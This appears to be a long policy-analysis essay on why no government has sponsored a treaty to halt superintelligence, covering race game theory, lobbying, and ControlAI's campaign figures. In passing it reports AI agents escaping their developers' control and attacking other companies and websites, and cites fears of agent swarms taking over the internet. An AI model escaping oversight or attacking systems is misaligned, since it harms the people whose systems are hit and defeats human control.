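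| United States | China | Payoffs with no danger (US, China) | Payoffs at a 10% risk of catastrophe (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Halts | 10, −8 | −1, −17.2 |
| Halts | Races | −8, 10 | −17.2, −1 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −9.1, −9.1 |

If there is no danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted.

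If the risk of catastrophe is above about 6%, a government that is sure its rival has halted does better by halting too. But if the rival races, racing is still better even at a 10% risk, because a country that halts alone faces the same risk and also loses the race. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes a mutual halt stable without making it safe to halt first. Halting first would make sense if a second racer added a lot to the danger, for example by raising the risk from 10% to 20%.

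Verification can also make cheating less attractive. Suppose there is no danger, but inspectors catch a secret project in time with probability *q*, and a government that is caught gets a payoff of −4. Cheating then has an average payoff of 10 − 14*q*, which is worse than complying once *q* exceeds 50%. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, inspectors need to catch only 18% of cheats. A government that fully expects its rival to cheat would need higher odds of detection to prefer complying to an open race. If catching the rival restored the halt, those odds would be about 82% with no danger, or 55% at a 5% risk. The payoffs are invented and other numbers would move these thresholds, but greater fear of catastrophe can partly make up for weaker inspection, and vice versa.

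The US government has largely behaved as predicted in the no-danger column. Trump told the UN in September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Later that week he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits, though ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Neither measure affects who is ahead, so two governments that intended to keep racing could accept both. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the name only reflects Trump's new term for AI in general.

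Winning the AI race may be worth less than the competitors assume. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would become military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the American government to control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. In the game, if winning were worth less than 3, each country would prefer a mutual halt even with no danger.

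Rivalry explains American and Chinese inaction well, but it does much less to explain why countries outside the AI race, such as Ireland and Brazil, have not proposed a treaty.

### What other governments could lose

Countries without leading AI companies would be asking for limits on a technology they mostly buy from others. Their joint statements ask for access as well as safety, as would be expected if they fear losing the technology. The September appeal published by the President of Finland calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The Paris Call, in the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and links its adoption to unprecedented economic and social progress.

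These governments want more AI, though neither text shows that anyone has threatened to cut off a country for proposing a halt. Under MIRI's agreement, members would keep today's models and non-members would lose access to hardware. But a sponsor would be vulnerable before the agreement took effect, while Washington still opposed it and American companies still supplied the sponsor's hospitals and banks.

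Such countries would have more influence together. Middle powers, meaning states with important economies or industries but no lead in AI, control parts of the supply chain that the superpowers need. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics for them. Both countries' leaders signed the September appeal. Middle powers are also markets for AI companies. In a statement during the UN meetings, the Future of Life Institute urged every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A coalition could make the supply of chipmaking machines and access to its markets conditional on a halt.

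Practical obstacles could keep this from working quickly. ASML's most advanced machines depend on light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate. The Dutch government has so far largely followed American policy on exports of ASML's machines, keeping the most advanced ones out of China since 2019. Withholding new machines would leave millions of existing chips running, while the coalition's own businesses could lose AI services at once. A large member that defected could attract the companies and data centres that the others had turned away.

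Convening talks takes far less power than imposing a halt. Canada had no means of forcing the United States to give up landmines when it invited other countries to Ottawa to discuss a ban. Lack of leverage is therefore a weak explanation for why no government has sponsored a treaty. Fear of losing access is a better one, because a government might lose access even if its proposal failed.

### How seriously governments take the danger

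A government that thinks the danger is remote has no reason to make the sacrifices a halt would require. It would probably respond to accidents with tests and incident reports, as most governments have.

Trump's doubts are on record. In *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he is described as having repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. At the UN he went further and said that people predicting AI would kill everyone were the same people who had made exaggerated forecasts about global warming, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

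Even the UN's scientific panel may not have alarmed governments enough for one to sponsor a treaty. According to Borenstein, the panel's September report warns of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. If a government takes "slight" to mean 1%, then in the game above it still scores 8.9 by racing when its rival has halted, and only 3 by halting too. MIRI argues that even a 10% risk would justify a halt, and it thinks the real risk is far higher.

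The leaders who signed the September appeal call the risks serious, but they cite scientists and executives for the warning that AI may develop faster than anyone can manage those risks. They were also responding to the attack on Hugging Face. Tests and incident reports are sensible answers to an accident that has already happened, and leaders can support them without taking a position on superintelligence.

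A government that accepts the danger might still not support a halt. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow. He still opposes stopping because he thinks careful developers can make the risk small. A minister could hold the same view. Governments have published too little about their estimates of extinction risk for anyone to tell which ministers doubt the danger and which think engineers can handle it.

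### Access to ministers

AI companies meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. The best figures are for Britain, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. An analysis that lgonza co-wrote found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and its allies in that period, and about one with the campaign group ControlAI.

The count at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, was 314 to none, or about five industry meetings a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held with everyone outside industry. Twelve AI organisations also employed outside lobbying firms, often several each.

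The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. It compares more than 50 industry organisations with one campaign group, ControlAI, and 530 meetings spread evenly over 50 organisations would be about eleven each. ControlAI was also concentrating on backbenchers at the time, and it has briefed the prime minister's office. In other ways the count is too low, because the records omit informal contacts and meetings with ministers' advisers. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was partly founded by ControlAI staff, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

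The figures also do not record what was said at the meetings. Many of the meetings may have been about data centres or government contracts, and companies may never have needed to argue against a treaty that no minister was considering. Showing that lobbying blocked a halt would require letters, minutes or testimony in which a company asked for that result and a minister acted on the request.

Lobbying does not seem to be the whole explanation, because on one occasion the American government wanted less international control than two of the country's leading AI companies did. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Amodei and Sam Altman were going to the UN to ask for oversight just after Trump had rejected it. On 23 September they and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. According to the Future of Life Institute,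 the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

The executives did not ask for a halt, however, so their access may help explain why governments discuss testing much more than prohibition. If it does, countries with small AI industries should be freer to sponsor a treaty, but none has. This is only weak evidence against the lobbying explanation, because companies also lobby abroad and nobody has published a similar count for Kenya or Ireland.

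### Legislators first, and not much time

Campaigners may also have made a mistake by approaching legislators first. Legislators can write bills and embarrass ministers, but in most countries only the executive can open treaty talks. ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no contacts and about three staff assigned to the work. This led to debates and an amendment before there was much discussion with ministers.

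Lobbying backbenchers first made sense for a small group, because they are easier to meet and can then put pressure on the government. But it meant that when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham for a ban in September 2026, campaigners had little support inside the departments that would have had to carry it out. The government heard the request, so ignorance does not explain its refusal.

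Campaigners have not always asked governments to sponsor a treaty. In a statement during the week when world leaders met in New York, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called on every country to adopt licensing, legal liability and market exclusion, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. These were national measures, and Aguirre did not use the statement to ask any of the assembled governments to convene treaty talks.

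Two years is a short time, though some campaigns have succeeded faster. lgonza and a co-author describe the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law. It launched in May 2005, the government announced a bill within about 18 months, and the bill became law in 2008. But the campaign had over a hundred staff, a coalition of more than a hundred organisations and a public that already knew about climate change. And its goal was a national law, which Parliament could pass without Russia or China agreeing.

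If time is the main obstacle, governments should move towards sponsoring a treaty as campaigners reach more ministers, even without a new disaster. But supporters of a halt think they lack that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

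### Milder measures on offer

A minister who wants to act on AI can choose a measure much less burdensome than a halt. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes one such measure, a one-page accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promise outside evaluators, independent board oversight and other checks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves the companies to police themselves.

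Amodei's plan of 30 November would have legal force and is the most developed alternative from a leading company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation based on five principles:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test models and audit companies
- evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement
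- governments would be able to pace frontier development more generally

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Even a 90-day wait would slow but not stop the cycle of AI building better AI, whereas MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

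In his earlier essay, Amodei explains this difference. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He considers today's models good subjects for that research and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This approach appeals to governments because it offers more safety while keeping the benefits and the American lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

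The plan cannot explain why governments did nothing before it appeared, and the British government had turned down a ban two months earlier. Other mild measures were available by then, including the testing standards in the September appeal. It is less clear whether such measures replace a treaty or prepare for one. Basu reports that Amodei called the White House accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Evaluators inside companies could give governments experience that treaty inspectors would later need, but they could also reassure ministers enough that nobody asks for a treaty.

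### Two campaigns that found state sponsors

Some governments have called for treaties on landmines and on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The leading military powers did not support either campaign.

The landmine campaign also had a milder option than a ban. In May 1996, states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Five months later, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in a year to sign a complete ban. Canada risked irritating the United States, which wanted to keep its mines in Korea, and embarrassing itself if few countries returned. It gave up little militarily because it had already stopped using, making and exporting the mines in January 1996.

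The autonomous-weapons campaign began in 2013, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty. On 23 September 2026, Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines cosponsored a forum in New York that called for negotiations to start in November. More than 70 states had already said they were ready to negotiate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

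Cosponsoring a forum did not commit these governments to anything, but they risked annoying the United States and Russia. A later treaty might also deny the cosponsors weapons they could want. Nigeria is fighting insurgents, and its defence minister, Christopher Musa, said that rules must assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States, and the Philippines depends on it for defence, yet both supported negotiations that the American government resisted.

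Sponsorship did not produce a treaty on AI weapons. Seven countries proposed negotiations at the CCW conference in November (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026), but the conference decides by consensus, so any state could block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from the perspective of a group that wants a treaty. A clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by two in the morning the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that might not be binding. Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the states had settled for "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

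| | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Halt on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the campaign to a state sponsor | About 4 years | About 5 years | None, 3 years after Miotti's draft treaty |
| Harm when sponsors came forward | Mines were killing and maiming people in many countries | Early systems existed; armed forces have since used some | AI agents have caused incidents, but nobody has built a superintelligence |
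| What sponsors would give up | A weapon they could do without | Possible future weapons | Future AI that they expect to make them richer |
| Value of a treaty without the great powers | High, since each member stops laying mines | Some | Low, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China |

The last row matters most for a prospective sponsor. Every country that joined the mine ban made some fields safer, whatever Russia did, but a halt signed only by Canada, Kenya and Finland would leave nearly all frontier training untouched. The sponsor would therefore need the two superpowers, and in a forum that works by consensus, either could block agreement, as Russia did in Geneva. Leaving the consensus forum, as Canada did, would avoid the veto but probably leave out the countries that a halt needs.

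The two precedents were chosen because they found sponsors, so they can't show how often campaigns find one. They do give a rough idea of how long it takes, and by either timetable it is too early to expect a campaign for a halt to have a sponsor.

### What the evidence supports

Trump's own statements are enough to explain why the United States has not sponsored a treaty. He expects to win the AI race, dismisses the danger and rejects international control, so lobbying and badly aimed campaigns are not needed to explain his position. His statements don't show whether his expectation of winning or his dismissal of the danger matters more. If an American president publicly accepted a substantial risk of extinction and still refused to negotiate, that would point to rivalry as the reason. China is slightly closer to that situation because Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, but he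 has not said how likely he thinks it is to escape.

The explanation must be different for the rest of the world, and a comparison with the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons helps to narrow it down. In the same week of September 2026, the Future of Life Institute shared a platform with six governments that wanted such a treaty, while no government proposed a halt on superintelligence. The institute's connections and skill, American opposition and a lack of leverage were common to both cases. The campaigns differed in how visible the harm was, how much the treaty would cost economically, how valuable it would be without the superpowers, and how long they had been running.

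The best-supported explanation on this evidence is that a middle power would give up more than it could expect to gain from a halt. It would have to argue against a technology it wants, over a harm nobody has yet seen, for a treaty that would do little unless two reluctant superpowers joined. It is unclear how much of middle powers' reluctance comes from doubt about the danger and how much from what they expect to lose, because a government with either concern would have signed the same appeals for testing.

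The campaign may simply be too new to have found a sponsor. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will be an early test, since legislators have already asked Burnham to use it to pursue a treaty. If a government sponsored one by 2028 without a new disaster or a change in Washington, that would suggest campaigners had mainly needed more time. If a government did so only after a serious accident, disbelief would look like the greater obstacle.

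The evidence that lobbying has kept governments from sponsoring a treaty is weaker, partly because public records contain little about it. Companies have clearly had more opportunity than campaigners to shape what ministers consider reasonable. The availability of milder measures does not seem enough to explain the lack of a sponsor by itself, because Canada had such a measure in 1996 and went beyond it within months. Milder measures may still matter more for AI, because the companies offering them also supply the technology that governments are afraid to lose.

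## What advocates count as progress

If campaigners for a halt mainly need more time, their results so far should show whether they are on course. ControlAI publishes the most figures, nearly all of which count the people it has reached and the politicians who have signed something. These are early steps in a plan meant to end with a treaty.

### ControlAI's chain from briefings to a treaty

ControlAI believes governments have not acted because they do not understand the danger. In a March 2026 post, Andrea Miotti argued that preventing superintelligence will take money, political will, diplomatic leverage and sustained attention, and that countries will commit these only if their leaders and voters are convinced of the risk. So the group informs legislators and the public, then asks for their open support. Under its plan, supporters press for national laws against superintelligence, and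 governments that fear it at least as much as nuclear war form a coalition and conclude a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Miotti thinks a ban will protect people only as long as somebody maintains the institutions that enforce it.

| Link in the chain | Latest results |
|---|---|
| Inform legislators | 279 briefed by March 2026; more than 400 in four countries by August |
| Inform the public | Over 160,000 messages from constituents to American and British legislators by January 2026 |
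| Gain public supporters | 125 in Britain by 5 May 2026 (93 at Westminster, 32 in devolved legislatures); over 40 in Canada by late November |
| Pass national laws | None; a bill that ControlAI drafted is before the British Parliament |
| Form a coalition of countries | None |
| Conclude a treaty | No negotiations |

lgonza and a co-author describe ControlAI's recruitment as a funnel with five steps: an unsolicited approach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. About 48.5% of the British politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. Even if all of the 160 or so meetings had been with newcomers, that rate would account for only about 78 signatures. Nearly 50 of the 125 signers presumably came by another route, such as email. Politicians who agree to meet an unfamiliar campaign group are also probably more open to persuasion than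 those who ignore it, so the rate would be lower across the whole of Parliament.

Far fewer politicians go beyond signing. The briefings led to 20 public statements about extinction risk, so at most about one in six signers made one. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, an adviser recalls a parliamentarian interrupting to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The adviser now brings up practical steps earlier in meetings.

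Mass emailing has produced few signatures. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent over 10,000 emails, and in a comparison, lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Samuel Buteau runs the Canadian campaign alone. Buteau, posting as Ishual (2026), reported in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having briefed over 135 of Canada's roughly 430 legislators since July 2025. More than 40 legislators publicly support the Canadian statement, equal to about 30% of the number briefed. That share is lower than in Britain, but the statement calls for an internationally negotiated ban, not just regulation. The total may include Bloc Québécois MPs on whose behalf one colleague signed. ControlAI says its staff have also testified before four Canadian parliamentary committees.

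Miotti expects each new supporter to make the next meeting slightly easier to get, and expects legislators to take the subject more seriously once their counterparts abroad do. The Canadian results fit the second prediction. Buteau has briefed more than twice as many legislators a year as each of the three British advisers did, though Buteau may be unusually good at it.

In Britain, however, the public count of supporters does not show the acceleration that Miotti predicts. The campaign had passed 100 supporters by December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, after gaining about eight a month. It then gained about five a month until May, and in August ControlAI's website still gave the total as over 125. This may be because ControlAI turned to recruiting for an outright ban, or because it had already won over the politicians who were easiest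 to persuade.

### Eight other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signers was a good result, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns on climate, the European Union, Palestine and international development. They chose the campaigns for variety and collected figures on recruitment, staff and the advantages each had at launch. Greenpeace and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited mainly outside Parliament, Greenpeace by gathering pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign by signing up local councillors. For each of the other campaigns, the last column below shows yearly recruitment per member of parliamentary staff.

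| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
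| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

According to the comparison, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, a rate that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched. It did so without insider founders, celebrity backers or existing public concern, while every other campaign had at least one of these. This is good evidence that a few capable people can get politicians to sign a statement about an unfamiliar danger.

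The claim that ControlAI was also unusually efficient is weaker, because Zero Hour may have recruited just as many supporters per staff member. ControlAI's speed also depends on who is counted and from when. Its total includes members of the devolved legislatures, and the adviser who gave the 140 briefings says the campaign began in September 2024, three months before the date lgonza gives. Counting only Westminster signers from September gives about 56 signers a year. That is still faster than Zero Hour, at about 45, but well behind the People's Pledge, at 87.

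The writers also have a conflict of interest, because ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. They invite criticism, but they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Some of their ratings are matters of judgment. For instance, they rate ControlAI's request as demanding, although a Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its own promise.

All eight campaigns are well known and relatively successful, so the comparison cannot show how often a campaign recruits quickly and then achieves nothing. Support can also shrink, as it did when the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

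The most useful comparison is the Big Ask, which had a government bill after 18 months and a law after three and a half years. After 16 months, ControlAI had its signatures, two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered. ControlAI would need a British law by about mid-2028 to match that pace, and it would still not have a treaty.

The Big Ask also won much more support in the House of Commons. Its 412 signers made up 64% of all MPs, while ControlAI's 93 Westminster signers were split almost evenly between the two Houses, so only about 7% of MPs had signed. Signing the Big Ask's motion was easy for MPs, but once a majority had signed, ministers could expect the bill to pass. Even a large minority may not be enough, since Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, about 30% of the House, and has not produced a law.

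### What MIRI and the Future of Life Institute count

MIRI can regard its work as useful even without gaining more supporters among legislators. Its 2024 communications strategy was to get its preferred measures into the "Overton window", the range of policies that people can propose without seeming absurd. MIRI's reasoning was that public demand would then make regulation more likely, even if those measures remained unpopular. MIRI (2025) listed among its work for that year a bestselling book, public appearances by the book's authors, conversations with policymakers and a large online supplement. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, added that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress.

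The range of acceptable proposals seems to have widened. In 2023 Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his proposed moratorium. By 2026, legislators in two countries had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Few elected politicians would have publicly backed MIRI's ideas if they were still considered unacceptable.

MIRI has also finished a draft agreement, which it presents as one example of what states could sign. Governments in a crisis have little time to write fifteen articles on chips, inspections and withdrawal, so a draft could be valuable even if nobody wants it today. But nobody can tell whether it is useful until governments look for one.

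The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small test of whether an incident would move governments to act, and they did not take up MIRI's proposed inspections or compute ceiling. The Sanders and Casar bill may, however, include some wording from the treaty published with the book. A much worse accident might increase governments' interest, but the draft agreement would need revising by then because its sixteen-chip limit weakens each year.

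The Future of Life Institute pays more attention to opinion polls, what national leaders say and the breadth of its coalitions. It praised the appeals leaders made about AI at the United Nations last September. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called them an inspiring "groundswell" that should dispel the idea that disaster is inevitable. Aguirre still wanted practical measures, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

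Four days later the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded in *We must pressure AI companies* to the leaders' joint appeal for control of frontier models. He said heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies could not manage the risks alone. He called the proposals for on-site inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps, but we need more". He warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability in return for accepting oversight. He also wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, and to invest in hardware for checking compliance so that a deal including the United States and China would be possible later.

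Brakel was probably right to give the leaders only partial credit, since they didn't ask anyone to stop training larger models. The Future of Life Institute's later statements were similarly mixed. On 5 November it responded to the American midterm results by saying that the "pro-human movement" was winning. Less than two weeks later it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Public opinion and company behaviour can easily move in opposite directions, and a halt depends on what the companies do.

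### Would failure look any different?

A useful measure of progress should look worse when a campaign is failing. The number of briefings mostly reflects how many people ControlAI employs, and it would rise even if no politician were persuaded. The total number of messages has the same flaw. Signatures are better evidence because politicians can refuse to sign. But the total falls only when someone leaves office or withdraws, so a stalled campaign could still report a record number of supporters every month.

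The share of newcomers who sign is more informative. Early on, several MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word despite a real chance of failure, and more than 100 parliamentarians then signed. That makes the signatures better evidence of progress than the number of meetings. They show that politicians will publicly acknowledge the danger, but not what they would give up to prevent it.

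Leaders' statements are ambiguous in a different way. A government moving slowly towards a halt might begin by calling for common tests, but so might one that wanted to look responsible while its companies kept racing. The September appeal fits either explanation. Leaders' next actions should help show which is right, especially if they involve giving something up.

Some sceptics doubt the whole chain because they think ignorance is not the main obstacle. One critic, replying to ControlAI's plan in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, described the disagreement as "mistake theory" versus "conflict theory". Mistake theory holds that leaders choose badly because they misunderstand the situation, so briefings can change their minds, while conflict theory holds that they understand their interests well enough and want different things. Donald Trump, who dismisses the danger and expects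 to win the race, could fit either theory. Miotti replied that the plan aims to inform the public as well as legislators, because only a strong public movement could drive governments to regulate.

### Campaigners or rogue agents

The incidents of 2026 make it harder to tell what campaigners have achieved. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The timing gives these claims some support. Canadian MPs began hearing ControlAI's witnesses in December 2025, both Lords debates took place in January 2026, and the data-centre amendment followed in March. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes of OpenAI's agents to May and their first attacks on other companies to July, so those incidents cannot explain the campaign's early results.

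A warning from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, might also have contributed. The House of Lords Library noted that in October 2025 the head of MI5 included loss of control over AI among potential future threats, and politicians who heard this may have been more willing to accept a briefing. The adviser who gave the 140 briefings agrees that outside factors have helped and expects their influence to grow.

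Events since the summer have several possible causes. Perrigo connected the British and American bills with growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) wrote that reporters had revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website. Sanders and Casar announced their bill that same week. Irwin found most of Congress busy with other matters, so even a run of alarming news had produced little legislation.

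AI companies were drawing attention to the danger too. In June, Scientific American reported that Anthropic had proposed a coordinated slowdown and planned to convene governments over the next few months. Some sceptics saw this as business strategy, since the company had just filed to go public. Whatever its motive, Anthropic could reach ministers more easily than ControlAI.

ControlAI's strongest claim to credit is for Alex Sobel's bill. It wrote the draft and had already worked with Sobel on the amendment in March. The incidents may have drawn more attention to the bill, but without the campaign Sobel would probably have had no text ready to introduce. ControlAI's influence on the American bill is much less certain. By May it had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices, which shows that it had access but not that it shaped the bill. The September appeal is even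 harder to credit to campaigners, because the leaders cited recent escapes and asked for tests, not a ban.

lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI must have been the main reason British parliamentarians spoke out, since they found nothing comparable in other countries. That was a reasonable argument in May. It became weaker in September, when two American legislators proposed a ban even though ControlAI had only about one person working on Congress.

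ControlAI could measure its effect more directly, because it approaches most legislators without an introduction. It could list similar legislators, brief a random half of them, and later compare how many in each half had supported a ban. Some legislators would talk to others in the opposite half, so the groups would not stay completely separate, but the comparison would still be far more informative than a list of everything that happened after the briefings.

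### From regulation to a halt

The British statement that 125 politicians signed asks for regulation, so ControlAI's plan depends on some of them going further, as a few clearly have. One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, later argued for a prohibition. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) wrote that all governments should in principle be able to agree on one, because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. Ben Lake, who had also signed, led October's Commons debate.

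ControlAI's advisers deliberately wait until politicians understand the problem before making the case for a ban. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers made a request to the prime minister, which suggests that the approach can work on a larger scale. But it is unclear how many of them had signed the earlier statement, or how many had wanted a ban from the start. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how often support for regulation becomes support for a halt.

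Voters may be harder to persuade. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians but argues that extinction is the wrong message for building public pressure, and that campaigners should start from people's existing concerns. That could attract more supporters, but they might settle for rules on jobs or children's safety. The polling suggests the same risk, since most voters preferred safety standards to a ban when they had to choose. Miotti avoids such broad coalitions partly because he does not want to strengthen a movement against technology in general.

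ControlAI thinks it could complete the chain with more money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of securing an international prohibition within a few years. In a discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader pointed to a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling" and asked why one estimate was 30% and not 3% or even 0.003%. Another reader replied that people on the forum often use such numbers to express how confident they are.

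That is a fair defence of making a rough guess, but donors should not treat the 10% as a measured return. ControlAI has good data on how briefings lead to signatures, but none on how signatures lead to laws or how national laws lead to a treaty, because neither has happened yet. Industry spending is also growing. Miotti cites nearly $130 million of AI-related lobbying in Washington in 2025. He says his estimate already allows for more lobbying as companies get closer to superintelligence.

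### Signs of movement towards a treaty

Better signs of progress would be decisions that cost a government or politician something, and that would be unlikely if support were shallow. Some could appear well before a treaty:

- **A recorded vote.** MPs who signed for regulation vote for a ban on superintelligence, especially against their party's instructions. A governing party could also put a ban in its manifesto.
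- **Officials with a mandate.** A foreign ministry assigns negotiators to a halt, publishes a draft text or invites other states to a conference.
- **Money for inspection.** A government pays to test compliance checks at a working data centre and lets foreign inspectors take part. Brakel's request for investment in verification would be a start.
- **A conditional promise.** A country passes a law that limits training once named rivals accept the same limit.
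- **Numbers between rivals.** The United States and China exchange advance notice of large training runs, or begin discussing a ceiling in FLOP.

None of these steps would guarantee a treaty. A government could fund inspection research and never use it, and a conditional law might never take effect. But each would be harder to dismiss as symbolic than another call for safety testing.

Britain's G20 presidency gives campaigners a useful deadline, the end of 2027. If ControlAI had 300 British signers by then, but no government had given officials a mandate or paid for a trial inspection, its recruitment would have succeeded but its theory of change would look much weaker. If one middle power had done both and ControlAI had gained no British signers, that would be better evidence of movement towards a treaty than 175 more signatures.
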